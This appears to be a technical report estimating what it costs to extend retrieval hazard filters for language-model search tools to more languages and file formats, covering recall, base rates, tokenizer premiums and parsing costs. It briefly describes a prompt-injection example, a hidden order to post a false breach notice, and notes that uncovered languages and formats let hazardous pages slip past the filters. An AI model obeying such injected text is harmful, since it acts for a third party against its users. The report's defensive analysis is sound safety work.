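# The costs of extending retrieval hazard filters to more languages and file formats

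## What retrieval hazard filters do and how their errors add up

A retrieval hazard filter is a check that can withhold a web page, file or tool output from a language model because it contains technical content that would help someone do serious harm, such as a method for producing a chemical or biological weapon. These filters became relevant once developers connected language models to search engines, document stores and other tools. A model with search answers from both what it learned in training and material that nobody selected in advance, in whatever language and file format the search returns.

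Most of these filters work best on English prose. A filter's recall is the share of hazardous items it flags, and its coverage is the set of languages and formats in which it detects hazards at a stated recall. A coverage gap is a language or format in which the filter does not run or has much lower recall. Closing a gap takes computing and time, and the extended filter also wrongly withholds some harmless pages. Scientists who work in languages other than English may lose access to the most pages.

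### From question to answer

Suppose a veterinary researcher in Brazil asks an assistant with web search how long avian influenza virus survives in poultry litter, and which disinfectants inactivate it. The question is ordinary farm hygiene, though it shares much of its vocabulary with work on dangerous pathogens. The system then goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model turns the question into search queries, perhaps in both English and Portuguese.
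2. The search tool returns links and the system fetches what is behind them: journal articles in English, a government bulletin in Portuguese as a PDF, a scanned thesis in Spanish, a spreadsheet of survival times.
3. Parsing turns each file into text that a filter can read. A web article needs little work. The scanned thesis is a set of pictures, so software must first recognise the letters.
4. The hazard filter scores each text, and the system withholds any page whose score is too high.
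5. The remaining text enters the model's context, the working text from which the model composes its reply.
6. The model answers, or it searches again and the steps repeat.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, divide the same path into four stages: query formulation, document retrieval, context augmentation and response generation. They observe that developers have concentrated their safeguards on the visible first and last stages, and that the middle stages are less understood. A hazard filter belongs in the middle, between document retrieval and context augmentation.

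The filter depends on the parser because it scores the text the parser produces. If the parser garbles the scanned thesis, the filter may give a low score to a page whose content it never received. This is harmless if the model gets the same garbled text, but it leaves a gap if the system passes the original images to a model that can read them.

Commercial toolkits now offer a checkpoint at this position. Microsoft lists four checkpoints in the documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool-response checkpoint, where a retrieval filter would sit, is still in preview and exists only for agents, meaning models that act through tools. NVIDIA's toolkit has "retrieval rails". According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, these can keep a retrieved chunk of text from reaching the model or alter it, for instance by masking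 sensitive data. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common, which fits the observation by Nawal and colleagues.

A checkpoint is only a place to put a filter. Microsoft's list of risks for it includes hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and several kinds of manipulation, but has no category for chemical or biological hazards. The settings can also leave the checkpoint without a filter. In one example from the documentation, an agent's guardrail screens user messages and final replies for violence but does not scan tool responses. Judging a product therefore requires knowing which checkpoints are active and what each one looks for.

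### How the filter differs from neighbouring checks

Most published evidence on filter accuracy comes from checks at other positions, so the differences matter for everything that follows.

| Check | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The user's message | A harmful request |
| Retrieval hazard filter | Fetched pages, files and tool outputs | Dangerous technical content |
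| Injection defence | Fetched pages, files and tool outputs | Hidden instructions to the model |
| Reply check | The model's answer | Harmful content on its way to the user |

The usual tool for checking prompts and replies is a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text, images or actions as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that a guard on the input stops bad requests early, which saves the cost of running the main model. A guard on the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

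Neither a prompt check nor a reply check can replace a retrieval filter. The Brazilian researcher's question is harmless, and a prompt check should let it through whatever the search then returns. A reply check would detect dangerous material from a fetched page only if the model repeated it in the answer, and by then an agent may already have used the material in further searches or in a file. The instructions given to guard models also tend to direct them away from documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studies guard models in systems that retrieve documents. Under one standard instruction, the guard model judges only the last user message, and under the other it judges only the last model message.

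Defences against prompt injection are easy to confuse with hazard filters because both scan the same pages. In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in a document, email or web page to take over the model's session. Microsoft sells a detector for these attacks, Prompt Shields, which runs on user input and tool responses. Its documentation gives the example of a document containing an order to post on the company blog that security has been breached. That text involves no hazardous science. A genuine laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen contains no instruction to the model, so an injection detector would not be expected to stop it. A detector's high score against injection is therefore not evidence of its recall on hazardous content.

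OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how one developer combined these layers. OpenAI uses separate training and monitors for injection. For biology, a fast classifier decides whether content concerns the subject, and a slower reasoning model then places it in a taxonomy of biological threats. This system scans user messages, external tool calls and the final output. The card does not specify whether "tool calls" includes the pages those calls return, and it describes the second model as sorting generated responses, so it is weak evidence for a retrieval filter in the strict sense. OpenAI also stops the agent from visiting certain websites. Blocking by address works equally well in every language and format, but only for sites already on the list.

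### Why removing the knowledge from training is not enough

A developer can also delete dangerous documents before training, so that the model never learns from them. The best available experiment suggests that this does not make a retrieval filter redundant.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, some of them on data with text related to biological weapons filtered out. The filter searched each training document for terms from a blocklist, and in one version passed the matches to a classifier for a second check. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the removed topics, and in one test format they did no better than chance.

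O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when the context supplied it. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract in context, because they could read the facts they lacked.

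One other defence, circuit breaking, did hold up in this test. It is a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it touches on a target topic, and it made the models resist answering even when they were given the abstract. It failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model on biothreat text, an attack that mainly concerns models whose weights anyone can download. The experiment was limited to small text-only models without instruction training, multiple-choice questions, and a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Still, larger models are unlikely to be worse at using an abstract.

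Removal is also rarely complete. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so about two thirds of the above-chance performance remained. They left open how much of the lost capability a user could restore by supplying information in the model's context.

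A longer version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper on the filtered models, notes that a person could use the same search tool to find harmful information without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is a fair objection to filtering retrieval, and a strong one for an English web page that the user could find and read alone. It is weaker when the model translates the page, reads a badly scanned table or assembles fragments from many sources, which are the cases that arise outside English prose. The paper also suggests that a provider could use the distinction between stored and retrieved knowledge to give only trusted users access to databases of dual-use material, which is useful for both legitimate work and serious harm.

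A hazard filter does not remove every risk of search. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that search agents gave harmful outputs substantially more often than the same models without search, and that unsafe queries strongly predicted unsafe outputs. Nawal and colleagues found that even relevant pages warning against a harmful act raised compliance with requests for it by 25% on average, and that compliance stayed elevated when a guard model screened input and output. The harmful details came from the model rather than the pages. There is no reason to filter out a page of safety warnings, so covering more languages and file formats would not solve this problem.

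### Recall, false positives and the base rate

A filter typically gives each item a score and flags the items above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also withholds more harmless items. Chen and colleagues studied this trade-off for training data by filtering at several thresholds and measuring how much harmful and useful knowledge each one removed.

Four quantities describe the result:

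- Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are hazardous.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous.

Suppose a filter with 80% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 pages, of which 10 are hazardous. These figures are illustrative, but a very low base rate is realistic for ordinary research traffic.

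| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,490 | 999,990 |

The filter flags about 508 pages and 8 of them are hazardous, a precision of about 1.6%. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the general formula is:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Better recall hardly improves precision, which would be only 2% even if the filter caught all 10 hazards. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall about sixtyfold, to roughly 0.0008%.

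Benchmarks can hide this problem. Artificial Analysis compared guard models on 7,232 user prompts, most of them from a collection in which roughly 7% of prompts are toxic. At that base rate, the filter from the example would have a precision of about 99%, only because the mix of material is different. Precision, and summary scores that include it such as F1, therefore do not carry over from a test set to live traffic. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, but only if the test items resemble the material being filtered. For example, Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier on synthetic documents gave no benefit when they added it as a second step in filtering real training data.

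A filter with a precision of 1.6% may still be acceptable, depending on what happens when it flags a page. 500 false flags in a million pages may be tolerable if each one only removes a page from one search, but they are a serious burden if each one ends the session or sends the account to a human reviewer. Operators can also pass flagged pages to a second check that takes more resources to run.

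### How errors add up within one task

Users experience errors per question, and a research question may draw on many pages. If each harmless page has a probability f of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance that a harmless question loses at least one of its n pages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 30 pages this gives:

| False positive rate per page | Harmless questions that lose at least one page |
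|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1.5% |
| 0.1% | about 3% |
| 0.5% | about 14% |

Because errors add up across pages, a filter for training data also makes a poor retrieval filter unless it is adjusted. The stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary, taking out 8.42% of pretraining documents with no measurable harm to the models' general abilities. If a retrieval filter flagged harmless pages at that rate, about 93% of questions that retrieve 30 pages would lose at least one harmless page.

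A vendor's false positive rate means little unless it is clear whether the rate applies to chunks, pages or whole requests. Some filters score each chunk of a page separately. If a question retrieves thirty pages of ten chunks each, the filter makes 300 checks, and a false positive rate of 0.05% per chunk affects about 14% of questions. A rate of 0.5% per page would affect about the same share.

The assumption that false flags are independent fails for specialist questions. Pages that answer a question about avian influenza share a vocabulary, so a filter that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the others. Consider 1,000 questions with 30 pages each and an average false positive rate of 0.5%, which gives 150 false flags. If the flags fall at random, about 140 questions lose a page, nearly always just one. If all 150 fall on 20 virology questions, only 2% of questions are affected, but each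 of those loses seven or eight pages on average. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so an average over all users would not reveal that the tool had become nearly useless to virologists.

How much a researcher loses when the system withholds a page depends on what else the search found. The other 29 pages usually include substitutes for an English review article, but a government bulletin in Portuguese may be the only source for local conditions, and the researcher may never learn that the system withheld it.

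Missed hazards also add up. If the same dangerous content appears on three pages and the filter has an 80% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 49%. Identical copies tend to receive the same verdict, so for them the chance is nearer 20%. The main argument for wider coverage is that if one of the three pages is in a language or format the filter does not cover, that page will get through, however good the filter is on the other two.

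### What wider coverage costs

Wider coverage takes more computing, adds delay and produces more false positives. Artificial Analysis calls a guard model a tax on every request because it adds time and expense without adding a feature that the user asked for. A check on the prompt can often run alongside the main model. Less of a retrieval filter's work can overlap with the model's, because the filter must finish checking a page before the model may read it, though it can check several pages at once.

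Computing bills, waiting times and false positives all vary by language and format. Guard models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the same passage needs more tokens in some languages than in English, so it takes more money and time to process. Formats differ mostly in how much work they need before filtering. Plain text needs almost none, while a scanned page needs image recognition. False positives vary because a score that reliably indicates danger in English may not mean the same in Portuguese or in text extracted from a damaged scan. A single threshold can therefore produce very different error rates.

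A small class of pages can produce a large share of the false flags. Suppose the operator in the earlier example extends the filter to 50,000 more pages in a new language, where the false positive rate is 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The filter then screens 5% more pages but produces about 250 more false flags, a 50% increase. At the old base rate, those 50,000 pages would contain an average of half a hazardous page. The true base rate could be much higher or lower, and the operator has no measurement of it because nobody has screened that class before.

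## Estimating the cost and delay of screening more languages

A guard model that reads retrieved pages costs money in proportion to the tokens it reads. For one task, the cost is roughly:

cost per task = pages × tokens per page in English × token premium × price per token + translation

- **Pages** are all the pages the system fetches, including those the main model later ignores, because the filter has to read a page before anyone knows whether it is useful.
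- **Tokens per page in English** is the length of a typical page, counted as if it were in English.
- **The token premium** is the number of tokens a text needs in its own language divided by the number its English equivalent needs. For English it is 1.
- **Price per token** is what the guard model costs to run. An operator who rents a guard can use the list price. One who runs it on its own hardware divides the hourly cost of the machine by the tokens it processes in that hour, so idle time raises the price.
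- **Translation** is zero unless the system translates pages before screening them.

The remaining, smaller costs come from the instructions sent with every call and the guard's output. That output can be a single token, but it may be a few hundred tokens per call if the guard reasons before giving its verdict.

Most tasks mix languages, so the operator applies the formula to each language and adds the results. If the Brazilian researcher's question returns 20 English pages and 10 Portuguese pages, and Portuguese has a premium of about 1.25, the guard reads about 8% more than it would for 30 English pages.

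### The premium depends on the guard's tokenizer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that its developers derived from a large body of text. It splits text in languages that were rare in that body into many short pieces. Each model family has its own tokenizer, and the cost of screening depends on the guard's tokenizer, not the main model's. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found a premium for Hindi of 1.57 on GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.43 on that of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. An operator who runs GPT-4o behind a guard built on Qwen2.5, and budgets with the first figure, will underestimate the cost of screening Hindi by a factor of almost three.

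Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences, each aligned with its English version, for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 22 of the 25 needed between 1.57 and 2.62 times as many tokens as English. The other three were Meitei in Bengali script at 3.07 times, Odia at 5.01 and Santali at 13.72. These ratios depend on the tokenizer. With the one used by Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, Odia drops to 1.43 and Santali to 1.81.

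*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on African languages. Premiums on the tokenizer shared by GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranged from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, a script for Mande languages such as Bambara. Amharic's premium was 7.36 on that tokenizer but 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. Premiums are generally lower for European languages. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) found an average of 1.23 tokens per word for English, 1.53 for Portuguese and about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. Greek varied most between tokenizers, from 2.29 tokens per word on Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 on Qwen3.

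| Languages | Tokenizer | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Indian | GPT-4o | 1.57 (Hindi) | 1.82 | 13.72 (Santali) |
| 25 Indian | Qwen2.5 | 1.94 (Mizo) | 4.54 | 9.73 (Odia) |
| 25 Indian | Sarvam-30B | 1.21 (Bengali) | 1.53 | 2.50 (Meitei) |
| 19 African* | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.35 (Hausa) | 1.88 | 8.92 (N'Ko) |
| 24 European* | Average of six | about 1.2 (Spanish) | about 1.9 | about 2.5 (Maltese) |

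The rows with an asterisk compare tokens per word, which is not quite the premium in the formula. The premium equals that ratio multiplied by the number of words the text has in that language and divided by the number it has in English. A Zulu word can carry the meaning of a whole English clause, so a Zulu text has fewer words than its English version. Somide's figure of 2.26 for Zulu therefore probably overstates the premium.

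None of these studies measured scientific text. Ovcharov found that the ranking of tokenizers hardly changed between legal, news and encyclopedic Ukrainian, but that encyclopedic text, with its names and technical terms, needed the most tokens per word. Formulas, numbers and Latin species names should narrow the gap with English, since they look the same in every language. An operator can measure the gap at little cost by running the guard's tokenizer on a few hundred abstracts that journals have published in both English and the other language.

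Romanized text needs to be measured separately. Hinglish, which is Hindi typed in Latin letters and often mixed with English, had a premium of 1.36 on Qwen2.5, compared with 4.43 for Hindi in its usual script.

A high premium does not necessarily mean that a guard will understand the language badly. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested general models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words took more tokens, but they could not separate this from the lack of training text in those languages. Somide found no such correlation for GPT-4o across 15 African languages. The cost of screening at a list price is proportional to the number of tokens. The cost of screening on one's own hardware is also roughly proportional if the guard reads pages in pieces of limited size. Lundin and colleagues estimate that doubling the tokens quadruples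 the cost, which would make the formula above far too optimistic, but their estimate is for training and treats all the work as growing with the square of the text's length.

### Long pages and context limits

The size of those pieces depends on how much text the guard accepts in one call. Uber limits each input to its guard model to 4,096 tokens to keep response times predictable. By Somide's counts, 4,096 tokens hold about 3,360 words of English but only 460 words of Amharic on the GPT-5 tokenizer, or 1,350 words of Amharic on Gemma 4's. The guard's instructions take up some of that space.

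When a page exceeds the limit, the operator can reject it, screen only its start, or split it. Uber's guard rejects over-long inputs, which make up 2.1% of its traffic. A retrieval filter with that rule would withhold long pages whatever they contained, most often in the languages with the highest premiums. Screening only the start of each page would leave the rest unscreened. Splitting the page requires more calls and gives the filter more chances to raise a false flag.

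Suppose that a page has 3,000 tokens in English, that the guard's instructions take 500 of its 4,096 tokens, and that each piece of a harmless page has a 0.1% chance of a false flag. For a question that retrieves 30 pages:

| Token premium | Pieces per page | Guard calls | Harmless questions that lose at least one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | about 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 90 | about 9% |
| 5 (Odia, GPT-4o) | 5 | 150 | about 14% |
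| 13.7 (Santali, GPT-4o) | 12 | 360 | about 30% |

The figures in the last column could be too high, because a piece of a Santali page holds much less content than a full English page and so may trigger the filter less often, and because false flags on pieces of the same page tend to coincide. They could be too low if the guard makes more mistakes in Santali to begin with, which a later section discusses. Splitting can also cut a dangerous passage in two, so that neither half looks dangerous. Overlapping neighbouring pieces reduces that risk, but an overlap of 10% adds roughly 10% to the tokens.

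A guard with a longer context avoids most of this. Zheng and colleagues evaluated their guard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, enough for the example page at a premium of 10. The token bill stays almost the same because the guard still has to process the whole page.

### How long the user waits

The total cost is the sum of the costs of screening each page, however the system schedules them, but the delay depends on how many pages the system screens at once. Published timings for two recent guards give a plausible range of screening times, although neither guard reads retrieved pages.

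*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the guard that Uber uses on user requests and agent replies. The guard answers with a single token, allow or block. Uber wants 90% of calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds. The model it chose took a median of 95 milliseconds when candidates were compared, and 19 to 25 milliseconds on Uber's later serving system. These times are hard to match on retrieved web pages, which consist almost entirely of new text. About 93% of the tokens Uber's guard receives are instructions and policy text that never change, so the system can store the results of processing them and only has to process a short message each time.

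In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a guard that reasons before deciding on each action an agent proposes. It writes an average of 195.5 tokens per call, which takes 599.9 milliseconds. On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, it ran 4.22 times per task and took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total time of about 35 seconds. The share was small only because the agents took so few actions, and 30 calls in a row would have taken 18 seconds.

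For 30 pages of one piece each, using 100 and 600 milliseconds per call:

| Schedule | One-token guard | Reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 3 s | 18 s |
| Five at a time | 0.6 s | 3.6 s |
| All at once | at least 0.1 s | at least 0.6 s |

The bottom row is a minimum because screening ends only when the slowest of the 30 calls finishes. If 90% of calls finish within 100 milliseconds, and the times are independent, all 30 will do so in only about 4% of tasks. An operator who screens pages in parallel should therefore look at the slowest 1% of calls rather than the median. On Uber's system, 99% of calls finished within 77 milliseconds at a load of 5 calls a second, and within 104 milliseconds at 50. A single research question with 30 pages would send more than half of that higher load in one burst. The main model can start reading the first pages that pass while the others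 are still being screened.

Language affects delay less than it affects cost, provided there is spare capacity. Somide treats the premium as a multiplier on response time, which is right for a chatbot that writes its answers in Amharic. A guard's verdict is equally short for every language, so only the reading takes longer. But splitting a page into three pieces increases the reasoning guard's time from 18 seconds to 54 if it screens them in sequence, or triples the number of simultaneous calls if it screens them in parallel.

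### Multilingual guard or translation first

The two main ways to screen a page in another language are to run a multilingual guard on the original, or to translate the page into English and run an English guard on the translation. The English guard needs no new training, and its threshold for English text can serve as a starting point.

Translation rarely saves money. The translator has to read the page with its full premium and write it out again in English, and then the English guard reads it. Let m be the premium, p the guard's price per token read, and a and w the translator's prices per token read and written. If the two tokenizers have the same premium, translation is cheaper only when:

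m × a + w < (m − 1) × p

Translating text before screening it cannot save money if the translator costs as much per token as the guard. With a premium of 3 and a translator whose writing price is four times its reading price, the reading price has to be below 29% of the guard's. Translation therefore rarely saves money unless the translator is a small, dedicated model and the guard is expensive.

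Translation is also slow, since the translator must write out the entire page. At about 326 tokens a second, the speed of the guard in *StepGuard*, a page of 3,000 English tokens takes around 9 seconds. Translating paragraphs in parallel would shorten the wait, but the translator would lose some context.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from prompts and replies rather than retrieved documents. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a system that detects a text's language, translates it into English if necessary and passes it to a 3-billion-parameter safety model. They tested it on 500 model responses and their translations. Accuracy was 97.20% in English and 70.38% across 132 languages, and they traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

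They also compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a multilingual guard from Meta that reads the original text:

| Language | Translate, then classify | Multilingual guard |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

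Translation outperformed the multilingual guard in four of the seven languages other than English, so neither design is clearly better. The two systems also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The most informative result is French, where X-Guard lost 27 percentage points and the multilingual guard lost 5. Because French is among the easiest languages to translate into English, this points to a weak translator rather than a flaw in the translation approach. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspect that extending their translator from about 50 languages to 132 with limited training data made it worse.

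Translation errors matter more for a hazard filter than these scores suggest. In one of their examples, a Maithili message about burning down an office was translated as a muddled passage about the Gaza Strip and damage to a building's foundations. The safety model still flagged it because the translation expressed an intention to destroy something. But dangerous technical content often depends on exact substances, quantities and conditions, and a translator that garbles those may make the text look harmless to the filter, while the main model receives the original page with every detail intact.

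A multilingual guard is the better default in languages where someone has measured its recall on technical text. Translation is worth its cost and delay mainly in languages that a translator handles well but no available guard does. Somide similarly concludes that applications should work in the original language if a capable model exists and go through English if none does.

### Costs that do not depend on traffic

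Training is cheap. Zheng and colleagues trained their guard on 7,000 examples in about 8 hours of processor time on H200 chips, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. Producing the examples took more work. In one batch, their automatic checks discarded 69% of the groups of examples generated by a language model. Upadhayay and Behzadan machine-translated about 39,000 responses into 132 languages to produce 5 million pairs of sentences or texts.

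Neither method shows whether the labels are right in each language. Upadhayay and Behzadan took their labels from a vote among several models and acknowledge that no human annotators validated them. A person checking a hazard filter's labels needs to read the language well and know enough science to tell a dangerous protocol from a textbook chapter. For some languages, few people can do both, and their time is likely to be the largest fixed cost.

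Upkeep recurs every year. Uber tests each change to its guard's policy on examples not used to design it, then runs it silently on live traffic, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. An operator that covers ten languages needs test pages and reviewers for all ten. Switching to a guard with a different tokenizer also means measuring every premium again.

### A worked budget

Marathi is a convenient example because its premium on the tokenizer of DeepSeek's models is almost exactly 3. The budget below covers one research question, first with 30 English pages and then with 30 Marathi pages of the same content. It keeps the earlier assumptions of 3,000 English tokens per page, 500 tokens of instructions, a limit of 4,096 tokens per call and a 0.1% chance of a false flag per piece. None of these figures was measured, so an operator should replace them with its own.

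The prices in the table are for one of DeepSeek's small general models, used as a stand-in for a guard. Arimbur and colleagues list its peak-hour price on November 5, 2026 as $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The guard is assumed to answer with one token in 100 milliseconds, which is optimistic for full pages. In the last column, the same model first translates the pages at 326 tokens a second.

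| | English | Marathi, original text | Marathi, translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard calls | 30 | 90 | 30, plus translation |
| Tokens the guard reads | 105,000 | 315,000 | 105,000 |
| Cost | 3.2 cents | 9.5 cents | 22 cents |
| Delay, one call after another | 3 s | 9 s | almost 5 minutes |
| Delay, all pages at once | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | about 9 s |
| Chance of losing a harmless page | 3% | 9% | 3%, if translation adds no errors |

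A guard that writes 195.5 tokens of reasoning per call would raise the first two costs to 3.9 and 11.6 cents. A better tokenizer would save more than this reasoning adds. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million tokens read and shares GPT-4o's tokenizer, on which Marathi has a premium of 1.82. With GPT-5 mini, each Marathi page would need two pieces instead of three, and screening all 30 pages would cost about 4.8 cents.

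The fixed costs can outweigh all of these. Suppose a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each of 2,000 Marathi pages, which costs $10,000, and upkeep costs another $5,000 in the first year. The $15,000 total adds 1.5 cents to each question if users ask a million questions in Marathi that year, but $1.50 if they ask 10,000, which is about 16 times the cost of the computing. At these prices, computing costs more than review and upkeep only above about 160,000 questions a year, so for a language with few users the estimate depends far more on reviewers' time than on the token premium.

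## Estimating the cost of reading more file formats

The costs in the previous section are for a guard that receives clean text. For many files, software has to produce that text first, so the cost of screening a file includes both parsing it and classifying the result. Parsing costs almost nothing for a web article, but for a scanned thesis it can cost more than fifty times as much as classification.

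The figures below come from parser tests that did not run a hazard filter on the parsed text, so any effect on a filter's recall is an inference.

### What each format needs

| Format | What the parser does | What often goes missing | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Strips out markup, menus and adverts | Text inside images | Classification |
| PDF with a text layer | Copies out the stored characters | Reading order, table structure, formulas | Classification |
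| Scanned page | Finds the layout, then recognises the letters | Handwriting, faint print, rare scripts | Text recognition |
| Table in a PDF or scan | Rebuilds rows, columns and headers | Links between values and headers | Text recognition |
| Data file | Reads the cells directly | Units and notes stored elsewhere | Classification |
| Code | Almost nothing | Context from other files | Classification |
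| Figure | Reads labels and estimates values | Often everything | A model that can read images |

**PDFs with a text layer.** A PDF exported from a word processor contains its own text. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) points out that the file stores characters and their positions, but not which of them form a heading or a paragraph. Copying the characters out takes little computing, but it can mix up the columns of a journal article. Older recognition software also added text layers to many scanned PDFs, so a text layer does not guarantee good text.

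Free software can restore some of the structure. In *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the free parser Docling ran on an ordinary processor and preserved 71.2% of the values checked in business and medical documents, about the same as Amazon's paid Textract service. But it passed only 11.9% of the checks in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (Rigal, Dupriez and colleagues, 2026), which used French pages selected because two other parsers disagreed about them.

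**Scanned pages.** *PaddleOCR-VL* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that works in two steps. One model finds the text blocks, tables, formulas and charts on a page and puts them in reading order, and a second model transcribes each one. Other parsers give the whole page to one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Transcription is usually the slow part of both designs, because the model writes its output one token at a time.

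These models sometimes get stuck and repeat a phrase until they reach a length limit. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such pages increased the processing time for one set of documents from 4.2 to 7.3 minutes. If the system passes the repeated text on, the guard also has several times as much to read.

Long tables take many tokens to transcribe, and the transcriptions are error-prone. Rangapur and colleagues' model scored 0.96 out of 1 on pages whose tables had up to 100 cells, which typically took about 600 tokens to transcribe. On pages with more than 1,000 cells, a full transcription took about 24,000 tokens and the score fell to 0.59.

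A spreadsheet needs no text recognition, but a longer one still costs more to check. At the earlier limit of 4,096 tokens per call, 500 of them for instructions, a 24,000-token table takes seven guard calls. Only the first piece contains the column headers unless the system repeats them in the others.

**Code.** Code is already plain text, so nearly all of the cost is classification. A guard that reads one file at a time may lack the context to tell what the program does. Code can also cause false positives, which a later section covers.

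**Figures.** *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) checked whether parsers extracted values from bar, line and pie charts with the right labels. Four of the seven specialised document parsers recovered 6% or less, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, recovered 64.8%. Rigal and colleagues found a similar gap for text printed inside figures. All but one of the specialised parsers passed 12% to 37% of the checks, and four of the five general models passed 73% to 82%.

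The gap may be closing, since OCRia-1, a small specialised model from Rangapur and colleagues, scored 85% on the chart test in October 2026. Neither test measured how well a parser describes a drawing, such as a diagram of laboratory equipment.

### Prices and speeds in 2026

| Parser | Price per 1,000 pages | Hardware or price date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR Full, self-hosted | $0.79 | One H200 GPU at $4.98 an hour, 0.57 s a page | Cardoso and colleagues |
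| DharmaOCR Full, self-hosted | $1.33 | One L40S GPU, 2.1 s a page | Cardoso and colleagues |
| Amazon Textract or Google Vision, basic text recognition | $1.50 | March 2026 | Cardoso and colleagues |
| Mistral OCR 3 | $2 | March 2026 | Cardoso and colleagues |
| Cheaper general vision models | $6.50 to $16.40 | April 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Google Document AI, generative extractor | $30 | March 2026 | Cardoso and colleagues |
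| Premium general vision models | $29 to $85 | April 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |

The cheaper general models therefore cost about one cent a page. That price includes marking each element's position on the page, which a hazard filter does not need, so plain transcription should cost somewhat less.

OCRia-1 could be cheaper than anything in the table. It parsed 10.21 pages a second on one B200 GPU with 64 requests running at once. At an assumed rental price of $6 an hour, that is about $0.16 per 1,000 pages. Its developers had not yet released it when they published these figures.

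List prices depend on what the service extracts. Joshi and colleagues give Textract's price as $15 per 1,000 pages, ten times the figure in the table, probably because Amazon charges more for extracting tables than for plain text. An operator who needs tables should budget for the higher price.

More expensive parsers are not reliably more accurate. On Brazilian Portuguese pages, the $30 service scored 0.640 out of 1, Google's $1.50 service 0.686 and DharmaOCR Full 0.925. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 13 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash on its lowest reasoning setting and scored lower overall. The rankings deserve some caution because, for DharmaOCR, ParseBench, RealDocBench and OCRia-1, the parser that came first was made by the company behind the test.

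Parsing can also take much longer than classification. Joshi and colleagues sent a one-page document to nine commercial systems and took the median of five calls to each. Textract was the fastest at 4.7 seconds, Gemini 3.5 Flash took 18.9 and the slowest system took 37.2. The guards in the previous section took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per call. At these speeds, parsing 30 pages one after another would take about 2 minutes on the fastest system and 19 minutes on the slowest. Parsing them all at once would take at least 5 seconds on the fastest and 37 seconds on the slowest.

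These were isolated calls, so a busy service may behave differently. Dedicated hardware can be much faster. OCRia-1 took 0.41 seconds for a typical page when it had the GPU to itself, and 30 simultaneous pages would take about 3 seconds at its measured throughput.

### When the filter has to pay for parsing

The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to extend a filter is its marginal cost, meaning what the filter adds to what the system would spend anyway. This depends on what the main model reads:

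- **The main model reads parsed text.** The system has to parse the file with or without a filter. The filter can reuse the text, so it adds only the cost of classification. The user would also have waited for the parser anyway.
- **The main model reads page images.** The system needs no transcription for its own purposes, so the filter has to pay for parsing, in both money and time.

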